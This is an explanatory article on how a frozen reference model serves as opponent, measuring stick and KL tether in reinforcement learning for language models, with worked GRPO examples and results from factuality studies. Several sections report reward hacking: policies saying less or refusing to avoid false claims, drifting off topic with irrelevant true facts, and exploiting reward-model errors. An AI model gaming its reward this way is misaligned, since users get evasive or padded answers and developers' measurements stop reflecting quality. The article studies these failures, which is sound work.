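# Using a frozen earlier model as the reference point for rewards, and how it fails

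## What the frozen model is and where it enters the reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one. Developers first train the model to predict a large body of existing text, then to imitate good answers to instructions. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well.

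Before a reinforcement learning run, developers often save a copy of the model and leave it unchanged while the original learns. The saved copy is the reference model, written π_ref, and the model in training is the policy, written π. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, links this practice to the model's starting point. Classic reinforcement learning begins from random behaviour, so there is little to lose, but a language model already has many abilities when the run begins and can lose them if training changes it too much.

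### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, repeats a short cycle:

1. The program takes a prompt from the training set.
2. The policy writes a group of answers to it (64 per question in the DeepSeekMath run).
3. A scoring procedure gives each answer a reward.
4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's group-relative advantage.
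5. An update to the weights makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the policy writes four answers, and they earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the good answer is 0.75 above average and each of the others is 0.25 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives advantages of roughly 1.73 and −0.58. Some implementations skip the division and compare each answer with the average of the *other* answers only, which gives 1 and −0.33. Lambert shows that, without the division, the two ways of averaging differ only by a constant factor, so the advantage can be read as how much better an answer is than the other attempts at the same prompt. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. When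 this happens on nearly every prompt, it is called saturation.

The reward can come from a rule that checks the final answer, a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer), or a judge (a language model that compares or scores answers). *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to reduce false statements in long answers. The judge split each answer into atomic claims, which are statements that can be checked separately, and tested each claim against source documents. An answer earned the main reward of 1 only if the documents supported all its claims.

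Under that rule, a model can improve its reward by making fewer claims, because this leaves fewer chances to be wrong. On a test of faithfulness to a supplied document, training one of the models, MiMo-7B, raised the share of fully correct answers from 35.0 to 82.3 per cent, while the average number of claims fell from 14.2 to 6.2. Some of the gain was real, since the accuracy of individual claims also rose, from 85.2 to 95.4 per cent. But Wang and colleagues report that overly brief, uninformative answers were a common failure in their experiments. They call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and they used the frozen model to counter it.

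### Opponent, measuring stick and tether

In a win-rate reward, the frozen model serves as the policy's opponent. One example is the "informative win-rate" of Wang and colleagues, in which a judge compares the policy's answer with the reference model's answer to the same prompt. The policy earns 1 if the judge, ignoring accuracy, finds its answer more informative, and 0 otherwise.

The frozen model can also provide a baseline for how many claims an answer makes. The program counts the atomic claims in both models' answers and divides the policy's count by the frozen model's. If the frozen model made 20 claims and the policy makes 10, the ratio is 0.5. The score cannot exceed 1, so an answer with 25 claims earns no more than one with 20.

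The most common use of the frozen model, by far, is to keep the policy close to it. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it measures how much more probable the policy's answers are under the policy than under the reference model, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over those answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. The KL penalty is this quantity multiplied by a weight β. It is subtracted from the reward, so moving away from the reference model helps the policy only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty.

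| Role | What the frozen model supplies | What the program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent (win-rate reward) | Its own answer to the prompt | A judge picks the better of the two answers; the reward is 0 or 1 |
| Measuring stick (claim-count ratio) | The number of claims in its own answer | Divides the policy's count by it; the score runs from 0 to 1 |
| Tether (KL penalty) | The probability it gives to each token of the policy's answer | Charges a cost, weighted by β, for the gap in probability |

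When the frozen model serves as an opponent or a measuring stick, it has to write an answer, and any flaw in that answer, such as padding, errors or an odd format, affects the comparison. A frozen model used as a tether only assigns probabilities to text the policy has already produced, so its flaws enter the reward through those probabilities.

The roles are also independent of one another. Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and used the frozen model as both opponent and measuring stick. The opponent does not have to be a frozen model either. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) rewarded the policy for its probability of beating a stored "ground truth" answer, and kept a separate KL penalty towards the model the run started from.

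### Why designers want something to compare with

In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute score, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. They therefore asked people to pick the best of four answers to the same input and trained a reward model on the choices.

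Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to all of those scores would not change how well the reward model fits the human choices, so developers have to choose the zero point. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper from OpenAI, shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had already used the initial language model to set both the zero point and the scale, by normalizing the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on its samples.

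Xu and colleagues argue that scores which are not comparable across prompts make training unstable, and that judging two answers side by side is easier than placing one answer on a scale. Their measure, a win probability, has a natural midpoint of exactly 0.5 when the policy's answer is identical to the stored one. The argument is sound, but it matters more for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method they used, than for GRPO, which descends from it. PPO needs a separate network to predict the expected reward. GRPO compares answers only with others to the same prompt, so a constant offset between prompts cancels out anyway, though a frozen answer still gives the judge something concrete to compare with.

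Another motive for keeping a model close to a frozen earlier version is to preserve its old abilities. The InstructGPT team saw performance fall on public language benchmarks during reinforcement learning, and tried to repair this by mixing the original pretraining objective back in. Their runs already included a KL penalty towards the frozen model, so the penalty alone had not prevented the loss. In one variant that Wang and colleagues trained without any such penalty, Qwen3-4B fell from 62.5 to 55.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while MiMo-7B rose from 49.2 to 66.6 per cent. They suspect that their data were of lower quality than Qwen3's original training data, and that this caused some forgetting.

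A reward model also learns from answers that some earlier model wrote, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested this by training a series of summarising policies against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asking people to compare the results with human-written summaries. People judged the summaries better after light optimisation but worse after further optimisation, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still justifies the penalty on the grounds that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

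Besides using a tether, one can keep the reward model up to date by collecting new human judgments on the policy's current answers. When Ziegler and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting policy 71 per cent of the time over one trained only on judgments of the original model's output. For simpler tasks of continuing a text in a given style, the new judgments made no clear difference.

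Those style tasks suggest another use for the frozen model. People judged only whether a continuation was, say, cheerful or vividly descriptive, so the reward didn't measure whether it was coherent or stayed on topic. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty for that, and treated the penalty as part of the definition of the task. Keeping a model close to a reference model can therefore preserve any qualities the reward doesn't measure, provided the reference model has them.

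### What the reference model is not

According to Lambert, the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. It is usually not the raw pretrained model, which only continues text. Lambert notes that, given the question "What is the capital of France?", a raw model might go on with more questions about capitals, while an instruction-tuned model answers "Paris". Almost any trained policy would beat a raw model, and keeping the policy close to one would push it back towards continuing text instead of answering. Wang and colleagues use a "pre-RL, baseline model", but one of their two starting models, MiMo-7B-RL-0530, had by its name already been through reinforcement learning. "Before training" in this literature means before the run in question. Unlike most, Ziegler and colleagues used a model with no instruction tuning,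 GPT-2, though for the style tasks they first trained it further on books.

PPO and GRPO also keep a copy called the old policy, π_old, which readers often confuse with the reference model. Lambert defines it as the policy at the start of a batch of updates. It generates the answers for the batch, and the program then compares each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the old one. Once an update has moved a token's probability in the desired direction by more than a set proportion, clipping removes the incentive to move it further. The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* refreshes the old policy at every step but keeps the reference model fixed for a whole round of steps.

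Clipping therefore limits how far the model moves in a single step, regardless of where the run began, while the KL penalty measures its total distance from the reference model. With a clipping limit of 20 per cent, a token whose probability rises by the full amount in each of ten batches ends up about six times as probable as at the start, even though every step stays within the limit.

The word "baseline" adds to the confusion because in reinforcement learning it also means an average reward that the program subtracts to make updates less noisy. GRPO's group average is a baseline in this sense, and it comes from the current policy's answers, not from a frozen model. Lambert shows that subtracting an amount that does not depend on the chosen answer leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces its variance.

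In GRPO, subtracting the score of the frozen model's answer from the reward of every policy answer to the same prompt does not change the advantages, because the group average falls by the same amount. Dividing all the rewards by the frozen model's claim count has no effect either under the DeepSeekMath formula, because the standard deviation shrinks in the same proportion. The comparison changes what the policy learns only if it alters the rewards less uniformly, such as by turning scores into wins and losses, capping them at 1, or adding them to other rewards.

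An earlier model can also serve as the baseline for an evaluation. The InstructGPT team reported how often people preferred each finished model's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, which they chose because its performance was near the middle of the models compared. This win rate was measured after training, so it did not affect the policy. A win-rate reward trains the policy to do well on the same kind of comparison.

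### Where the idea came from

The tether is the oldest of the three roles. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalised for departing from a prior way of acting. Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied it to sequence generation in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They kept a fixed copy of a network trained on existing melodies or molecules, so that rewards for musical rules or drug-like properties would not overwrite what the network had learned from data. In 2019, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* applied the tether to chat, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to GPT-2. The summarisation work of 2020 and InstructGPT in 2022 made it a standard part of training on human feedback.

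Lambert describes a KL penalty towards a reference model as the most popular safeguard against over-optimisation, and says most training on human feedback uses one as of 2026. But when models are trained on problems with checkable answers, Lambert says, many implementations switch the penalty off entirely.

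## Rewarding answers that beat the frozen model's answers

A win-rate reward requires a reference answer, a comparison against it, and a rule that turns the comparison into a number. Designers make different choices for all three, and under GRPO the rule determines whether the reference model affects learning at all.

### Choosing the opponent's answer

A frozen model doesn't change during the run, so the program can generate its answers once, before training, and store them. Xu and colleagues do this. For each prompt, they sample several answers from the instruction-tuned model that the run starts from, score them with a reward model and keep the best one as the "ground truth" answer.

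Xu and colleagues also used a small model to test how much the choice of sample matters. Training against the best of 30 samples gave an overall score of 41.7 on their internal tests, compared with 39.2 for training against a single random sample. With more than 30 samples the score fell slightly, which they attribute to errors in the reward model that picks the best one. Oddly, training against the *worst* of five samples (40.1) also beat training against a random one. They attribute this to consistency, because a random sample may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so a win means something different each time. The gaps are small, so this is weak evidence at best.

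The stored answer can also come from a different model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model on open-ended conversations, where each prompt had one fixed answer to beat, written by another model. Designers can set the difficulty by choosing a stronger or weaker opponent model, whereas the strength of a frozen copy of the policy is fixed. Reflection AI kept the first candidate answer for each prompt that passed checks for accuracy and up-to-date information, and dropped the 2.6 per cent of prompts for which no candidate passed.

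### Turning a comparison into a number

Many reward models score one answer at a time. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests, converts two such scores into the probability that one answer wins:

P(y beats y_ref) = σ(r(y) − r(y_ref))

Here r(y) is the score of the policy's answer, r(y_ref) is the score of the reference answer, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Developers usually train reward models with this formula, so the gap between two scores already has this meaning.

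Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use this probability as the reward and call the method Preference As Reward. They average it over M reference answers to the same prompt:

reward = (1/M) · Σ σ(r(y) − r(y_ref,m))

Suppose the policy's answer scores 4 and two reference answers score 1 and 5. The probabilities of beating them are 0.95 and 0.27, so the reward is their average, 0.61, which is the chance of beating a reference answer picked at random. Averaging the two reference scores first would give 0.73. Fu and colleagues use ten reference answers by default but found that one worked about as well. They chose the sigmoid partly because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the gap in scores starts near zero, where the curve is steepest. The curve flattens as the policy's lead grows.

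A judge that reads both answers together needs more care, because its verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Xu and colleagues therefore query their judge twice. They ask whether the policy's answer is better than the reference answer and record the probability of "yes". Then they swap the two answers and record the probability of "no". The reward is the average:

reward = ½ · [p(yes | is y better than y_ref?) + p(no | is y_ref better than y?)]

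If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the reward is their average, 0.7. Identical answers get a reward of 0.5, however strongly the judge favours one position, because both queries are then the same text and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1.

Querying the judge a second time, with the answers in the opposite order, improved accuracy modestly. On comparisons similar to its training data, the judge agreed with human labels 68.3 per cent of the time in one order and 68.4 per cent in the other, and averaging its two judgments raised agreement to 69.5 per cent. On less familiar prompts the figures were 74.4 and 70.5, and averaging gave 74.4, no better than the better order alone. Averaging is still sensible, since a designer can't know in advance which order will be better.

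GRPO allows a fix that takes one query instead of two. Reflection AI chose one order for each prompt and kept it for every answer in the group. If the judge adds a small bonus to whichever answer comes first, either every answer in the group gets the bonus or none does, so subtracting the group average removes it. The bonus cancels exactly only if it is the same size for every answer.

The simplest rule gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, as in the "informative win-rate" from Wang, Yang and colleagues' study of long answers. If the judge sees the two answers in both orders, its verdicts can disagree. Fu and colleagues count such disagreements as half a win for each side when they measure win rates on test prompts. A 0/1 reward treats a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one, so it can't distinguish between two answers that both beat the reference.

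A probability keeps more of that information, but only if it reflects how close the comparison was. According to *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), it often doesn't when the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because the probability of the verdict word collapses and becomes a poor measure of quality. *RRC* builds the reward from rankings instead. In one version, the judge compares each policy answer with several answers from the reference model, and the reward depends on how many it beats. With four reference answers, there are five possible results instead of two. This requires more judging, with 32 comparisons per prompt for eight policy answers and four reference answers. In another version, the policy's answers compete with one another and no frozen model is involved. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, the model trained with ranking rewards scored 41.3 per cent,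 compared with 35.8 per cent when the rewards came from verdict probabilities.

Reflection AI had its judge choose one of five levels, from "strongly disfavored" to "strongly favored", which the program mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1. This worked better than scoring each answer separately, which confined the rewards in each group to about a quarter of the available range.

### Why subtracting the reference score does nothing under GRPO

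It may seem that the simplest way to reward improvement is to subtract the reference answer's score, c, from the policy's score. Under GRPO, however, the group average falls by c as well, so the advantages stay as they were:

(r_i − c) − (average − c) = r_i − average

Dividing by the standard deviation makes no difference, since the spread of the rewards stays the same.

Suppose four answers score 4, 2, 1 and 1. The table shows their advantages, divided by the standard deviation, for a weak reference answer that scores 1.5 and a strong one that scores 3.

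| Reward | Advantages, reference scores 1.5 | Advantages, reference scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| Score minus reference score | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Sigmoid of the difference | 1.55, 0.21, −0.88, −0.88 | 1.68, −0.16, −0.76, −0.76 |
| Score capped at the reference score | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90 |

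The top two rows are identical, and replacing the weak reference answer with the strong one doesn't change them. In the other rows, the reference answer matters because the rule treats scores above and below it differently. Under the 0/1 rule, for example, the answer that scores 2 gets the same reward as the best answer when the reference is weak and the same reward as the worst when the reference is strong. Under the sigmoid, switching from the weak reference to the strong one has a smaller effect, but it still changes a small push towards that answer into a small push away from it.

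*GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, draws the related conclusion that what matters under GRPO is whether the scores rank the answers correctly. A judge can score every answer in a group too high without doing harm, but if it ranks a worse answer above a better one, it pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

Subtraction can still help in PPO, which trains a separate network to predict the reward. Fu and colleagues describe the contrastive reward of Shen and colleagues, which subtracts the scores of several reference answers and averages the results. This removes differences between easy and hard prompts that the network would otherwise have to learn. Fu and colleagues found that their sigmoid reward made less difference under GRPO than under PPO.

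With win-rate rewards, it is unclear whether PPO's prediction network should receive the reference answer, because the reward depends on that answer but the policy never receives it. Xu and colleagues tried both options, and providing the answer to the network gave better results in five of six areas, including reasoning (39.5 against 36.8).

The cancellation also depends on comparing every answer in the group with the same reference answer. If the program generated a new reference answer for each policy answer, it would subtract a different amount each time. An answer could then earn a higher reward just because it was compared with a weaker reference answer.

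### Winning as a guardrail for accuracy

Xu and colleagues make beating the reference answer the main goal. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) give it a supporting role: keeping answers useful while another part of the reward encourages accuracy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to reason before giving long answers to factual questions.

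In early experiments, they found that a model could score well by changing the subject. One model, asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", identified him as an immigration attorney, added that details about his work were not readily available, and continued with a long list of correct facts about immigration law. To discourage this, they combined three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·1[y beats y_ref]

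A program splits the answer into T claims and checks them against web search results, which support F of them. The terms work as follows:

- F/(T + 1) measures accuracy. Adding 1 prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also favours longer answers: one correct claim earns 0.5, while ten correct claims earn 0.91.
- λ·log(1 + F) rewards detail, with diminishing returns. Going from 10 to 20 supported claims adds about three times as much as going from 40 to 50.
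- μ·1[y beats y_ref] adds μ if a judge prefers the policy's answer to the reference model's answer, and nothing otherwise.

An answer in the wrong format receives −1 instead.

The main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so winning was worth little compared with accuracy. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 earns 0.73 for accuracy, and a win adds about as much as four more supported claims. The policy wrote four answers per prompt, and the program subtracted the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. If only one answer wins, the win term raises its advantage by 0.075 and lowers each of the others by 0.025. If all four win or all four lose, the term cancels out.

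The judge during training was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself. It received the question and the policy's answer, with instructions to write its own answer and then decide which of the two was better, with no need to consider factual accuracy. Using one small model for both tasks avoided running a separate copy to produce reference answers. Chen and colleagues report that this worked reasonably well, though they didn't try stronger judges.

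Unlike in the standard comparison, the judge sees the policy's answer while writing the reference answer, so it can borrow from it. The judge also writes a new reference answer for every comparison, so four answers to the same prompt may be compared with four different references. The policy's answer always comes first, so any preference the judge has for one position is not averaged out.

For the final evaluation, Chen and colleagues used a stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to compare each trained model with the original Llama model. The results below are averages over six sets of factual questions.

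| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and winning (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

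Training on accuracy alone made the answers more accurate and more detailed, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding a reward for detail improved both measures but lowered the trained model's win rate against the original further, to 36.9 per cent. Chen and colleagues read these answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

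Adding the win-rate term to accuracy raised the win rate from 43.5 to 54.4 per cent, which was worth the loss of 1.6 percentage points of accuracy and one supported claim per answer. When detail also earned a small reward, accuracy was 67.1 per cent with the win-rate term and 74.5 per cent without it. A likely reason is that the term discouraged safe, off-topic facts, which accounted for much of the higher figure.

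Even with the term in place, the win rate fell to 45.7 per cent when the weight on detail was ten times as large. The main model's 54.4 per cent is an average over question sets with very different results, from 65.2 per cent on LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about specific topics, to 47.1 per cent on the hard questions in another set, Factory.

Chen and colleagues also trained the model with direct preference optimization, a method that lacks the term and learns from a fixed collection of better and worse answers, in this case chosen for accuracy. That model reached almost the same accuracy, 67.8 per cent, but won only 37.8 per cent of comparisons. This supports including the term, though the two methods differ in other ways too, so the ablation in the table is a better test of its effect.

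The main reason for caution is that the evaluation resembles the training. In both, a language model compares the policy's answer with one from the same original model. The evaluation used a different and much stronger judge, which reduces the risk that the policy had only learned the training judge's preferences, but no human raters checked the results.

### An attempt to reproduce the result

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Chen and colleagues' method and, separately, with four others, then compared the results on the same tests. None of the methods made the model substantially more accurate. With Chen and colleagues' method, the share of supported claims fell from 35.1 to 34.2 per cent in biographies and rose from 61.8 to 62.4 per cent on a set of general factual questions. Chen and colleagues had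 reported gains of about 20 percentage points on similar questions.

In the reproduction, Amatya and colleagues first trained without the win-rate term, then repeated the training with it and found no measurable benefit. The term should mainly keep answers relevant, but when they counted only relevant claims, the supported share on biographies was 30.1 per cent with the term and 31.6 per cent without it. On the general questions, it was about 47 per cent either way.

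They add that the judge preferred the trained model's answers in about a third of cases, so the term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3. This small average is weaker evidence than it looks, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group. If every answer had a one-in-three chance of winning, about four groups in five would contain both winners and losers, so the term can still influence training. The comparison between the two runs is stronger evidence.

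When the model knows little about a person, a weight of 0.1 on beating the frozen model's answer is too small to make staying on topic worthwhile. In the first run, the model was asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The accuracy term gave this answer 0.93. Under the full reward, losing the comparison would have forfeited only 0.1. An answer that stayed on the subject but had support for just a third of its claims would have earned less than half as much, even if it won.

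Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36 per cent of the biographies from the model trained with this reward, and describe this as reward hacking. The reward does rise with the number of such claims. But the share ranged from 36 to 46 per cent across all the methods that gave long answers, so this model was at the low end. The reward failed to remove irrelevant claims, but this result doesn't show that it caused them.

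The fall on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, should be read with similar caution. Accuracy dropped from 41.6 to 23.1 per cent, but almost all of the drop happened before reinforcement learning, when the method trains the model to imitate examples of careful reasoning. Accuracy was already down to 23.6 per cent after that stage, so the drop provides little evidence about the effect of the win-rate term or any other part of the reward.

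The reproduction was also much smaller than the original. It ran for 400 steps, about 11 per cent of the published training, and used a low-rank adapter, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's own weights fixed, whereas Chen and colleagues trained all the weights. Amatya and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. In the first run, the average reward rose by only 0.014. If training barely changed the policy, adding or removing one term could hardly make a visible difference. Amatya and colleagues also say that the run tests a tenth of the training budget rather than the method itself.

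Given their results, the original ablation is still the best evidence that a win-rate term can keep accurate answers useful, but it has not been independently confirmed. A fairer test would run the full training with and without the term, use several random seeds, and have people judge whether the answers address the question.

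## Rewarding as many claims as the frozen model made

A win-rate reward relies on a judge to decide whether an answer is informative enough, while the claim-count ratio rewards the policy for making as many claims as the frozen model made on the same prompt. Wang and colleagues at Peking University and Xiaomi tried both because their policy had learned to avoid false claims by saying less.

### Why an all-or-nothing reward shortens answers

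Their main reward for a long answer had three parts:

R = f_claim − 0.2·p_format − 0.2·p_density

- f_claim is 1 if the judge finds support for every claim in the answer, and 0 otherwise.
- p_format is 1 if the text is garbled or repeats itself, and 0 otherwise.
- p_density is the judge's rating of how thin the answer is: 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some extra information, and 1 for one that answers the question and stops.

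This reward already discouraged brevity, but only weakly. A bare answer without errors earns 0.8. A rich answer earns 1 if it is flawless and 0 if it contains even one unsupported claim, so it earns more on average only if its chance of being flawless is above 80 per cent.

The original models were far below that level. The table shows results on three tests before and after 140 training steps: Facts Grounding (questions about a supplied document), FActScore (biographies) and LongFact (detailed questions on specific topics). The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were accurate.

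| Test and model | Fully correct answers | Claims per answer | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts Grounding, MiMo-7B | 35.0% → 82.3% | 14.2 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 5.9 |
| Facts Grounding, Qwen3-4B | 47.1% → 82.4% | 8.5 → 4.5 | 7.1 → 4.2 |
| FActScore, MiMo-7B | 1.0% → 21.2% | 19.7 → 9.6 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| FActScore, Qwen3-4B | 5.0% → 44.0% | 16.6 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 |
| LongFact, MiMo-7B | 32.0% → 43.0% | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.4 |
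| LongFact, Qwen3-4B | 38.0% → 74.7% | 22.6 → 11.2 | 20.3 → 10.8 |

MiMo-7B's answers shrank by about half on both Facts Grounding and FActScore. On Facts Grounding, the average answer lost about six true claims and about two false ones. In the FActScore biographies, it lost more than nine false claims and less than one true one. Part of the fall in claims in the biographies came from refusals, which rose to about 20 per cent of questions for MiMo-7B and 30 per cent for Qwen3-4B. The scoring counts a refusal that makes no claims as fully correct.

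The Facts Grounding figures also need some caution because GPT-OSS-120B was the judge both in training and in that test. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the other two tests.

Checker errors also push the policy towards short answers. Wang and colleagues told their judge to be extremely strict and to treat a claim as unsupported unless it could quote clear evidence. If a checker wrongly rejects 3 per cent of true claims, an answer with 14 true claims passes 65 per cent of the time and one with 6 passes 83 per cent, so even an error-free policy would gain from brevity. Such errors are common in at least one widely used checker, VeriScore. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, 97 per cent of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65 per cent of its rejections were.

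Rewarding the *share* of supported claims avoids punishing a long answer for a single error. Wang and colleagues found that this slightly improved accuracy for individual claims but had little benefit for whole answers. The model also still has a reason to be brief, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty and earns the same perfect share, as Chen and colleagues point out.

### Two remedies tied to the frozen model

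Wang and colleagues then tested two other ways to discourage thin answers. The informative win-rate and the claim-count ratio both compare the policy's answer with the frozen model's.

The win-rate did not meaningfully raise the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suggest that the frozen model's long answers contained so many false statements that the judge kept preferring the policy's shorter, more accurate ones, despite instructions to ignore accuracy. They did not test this hypothesis.

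This explanation is more convincing for the training questions without a supplied document than for those with one. In biographies, 81 per cent of the frozen MiMo-7B's claims were false, but on Facts Grounding and LongFact only about 15 per cent were. The questions without a document probably resembled the biographies, because Wang and colleagues built them from trivia questions that MiMo-7B answered correctly in only some of eight attempts. The wording of the criterion may also have mattered, because the judge compared information *density*, and a short answer can carry more information per sentence than a long one. One could test the explanation directly by correcting the false claims in the frozen model's answers, keeping their length, and seeing whether the verdicts change.

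If the judge did prefer nearly every answer from the policy, the bonus cancelled out in most groups and had little effect.

The ratio made answers longer, mainly late in training, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the three penalties on Facts Grounding, LongFact and FActScore. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither remedy resolves the conflict, and that developers must choose between concise, accurate answers and detailed ones with more errors.

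### What the ratio pays for

A simplified example shows when the ratio can work. It is an illustration, not a model of the actual runs. Suppose the frozen model made 14 claims, the policy makes n claims, and each is true with probability a, independently of the others. If the ratio has a weight of 0.2, the expected reward is:

aⁿ + 0.2·min(1, n/14)

| Chance that each claim is true | 1 claim | 6 claims | 14 claims | 28 claims |
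|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At 99 per cent accuracy, matching the frozen model's 14 claims earns a higher expected reward than making 6. At 95 per cent, making 6 claims earns more than making 14, and making only one earns more than either. This small drop in accuracy reverses the incentive because the ratio adds only about 0.014 to the reward per claim, while the first claim lowers the expected accuracy reward by 0.01 at 99 per cent accuracy and by 0.05 at 95 per cent.

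The bottom row shows a different problem. At 50 per cent accuracy, an answer with six claims almost certainly contains an error, so adding more claims barely raises the chance of one. Each added claim still increases the reward by 0.014, whether it is true or false, so an answer with 14 claims scores higher than one with 6.

GRPO can amplify this small reward. Suppose four answers to a prompt make 6, 8, 10 and 14 claims, and each contains an error. Their rewards are 0.09, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.20, which give advantages of −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces the longest answer even though it contains an error. This may partly explain why the ratio lowered accuracy, but Wang and colleagues did not examine it. They also used dynamic sampling, which discards groups with nothing to learn from and may have removed some of these cases.

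The formula overstates how much length reduces the chance of a flawless answer, because errors tend to cluster in some answers and leave others with none. On Facts Grounding, the frozen MiMo-7B averaged 14.2 claims per answer, and 85.2 per cent of them were accurate. The formula predicts from these figures that about 10 per cent of answers will be flawless, but the measured share was 35 per cent.

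The cap at 1 limits how much a policy can gain by padding. Without it, 70 false claims would earn 1.0 in this example, as much as a flawless answer earns from the accuracy term. But the cap also means a policy gains nothing by making more claims than the frozen model did, even when it could add true ones.

Below the cap, every claim counts equally, so a false date, an obvious remark and the central fact of the answer all add the same amount. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) proposes a measure of coverage that weights facts by relevance and importance, and finds that current models cover the most important facts better than the full set of relevant facts.

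The count is also noisy. When Amatya and colleagues ran the same claim extractor twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists less than half the time. This noise affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. The judge prompt in Wang and colleagues' appendix goes through an answer sentence by sentence, so if the ratio uses the resulting list, a policy could raise its score by splitting one sentence into two.

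### When the frozen model's claims were mostly false

The ratio treats the frozen model's number of claims as the right number to make. In biographies, the frozen MiMo-7B made 19.7 claims, of which about 3.8 were true. An edit that kept every true claim and deleted every false one would score only 0.19. To reach 1, the policy would have to add 16 more claims about people it evidently knew little about. On Facts Grounding, where most of the frozen model's claims were true, the same edit would score 0.85, so the target is reasonable there. The ratio therefore encourages the policy to invent claims most strongly where the frozen model was least reliable.

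*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) also trained Qwen3 models with an all-or-nothing reward, and one result came close to this ideal edit. On biographies, the larger model's claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 per answer, while its correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. A claim-count ratio would have scored this result at about 0.45 and pushed the policy to put the missing claims back.

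It is unclear why Chen, Asai and colleagues' model kept its true claims when Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B lost almost half of its true claims in biographies. One difference is that Chen, Asai and colleagues withheld the reward only if retrieved documents contradicted the answer, so a true claim with no evidence either way didn't lose the model its reward. They also kept a KL penalty, which Wang and colleagues had removed. The two studies also used different checkers and model sizes, so their results don't show which difference mattered.

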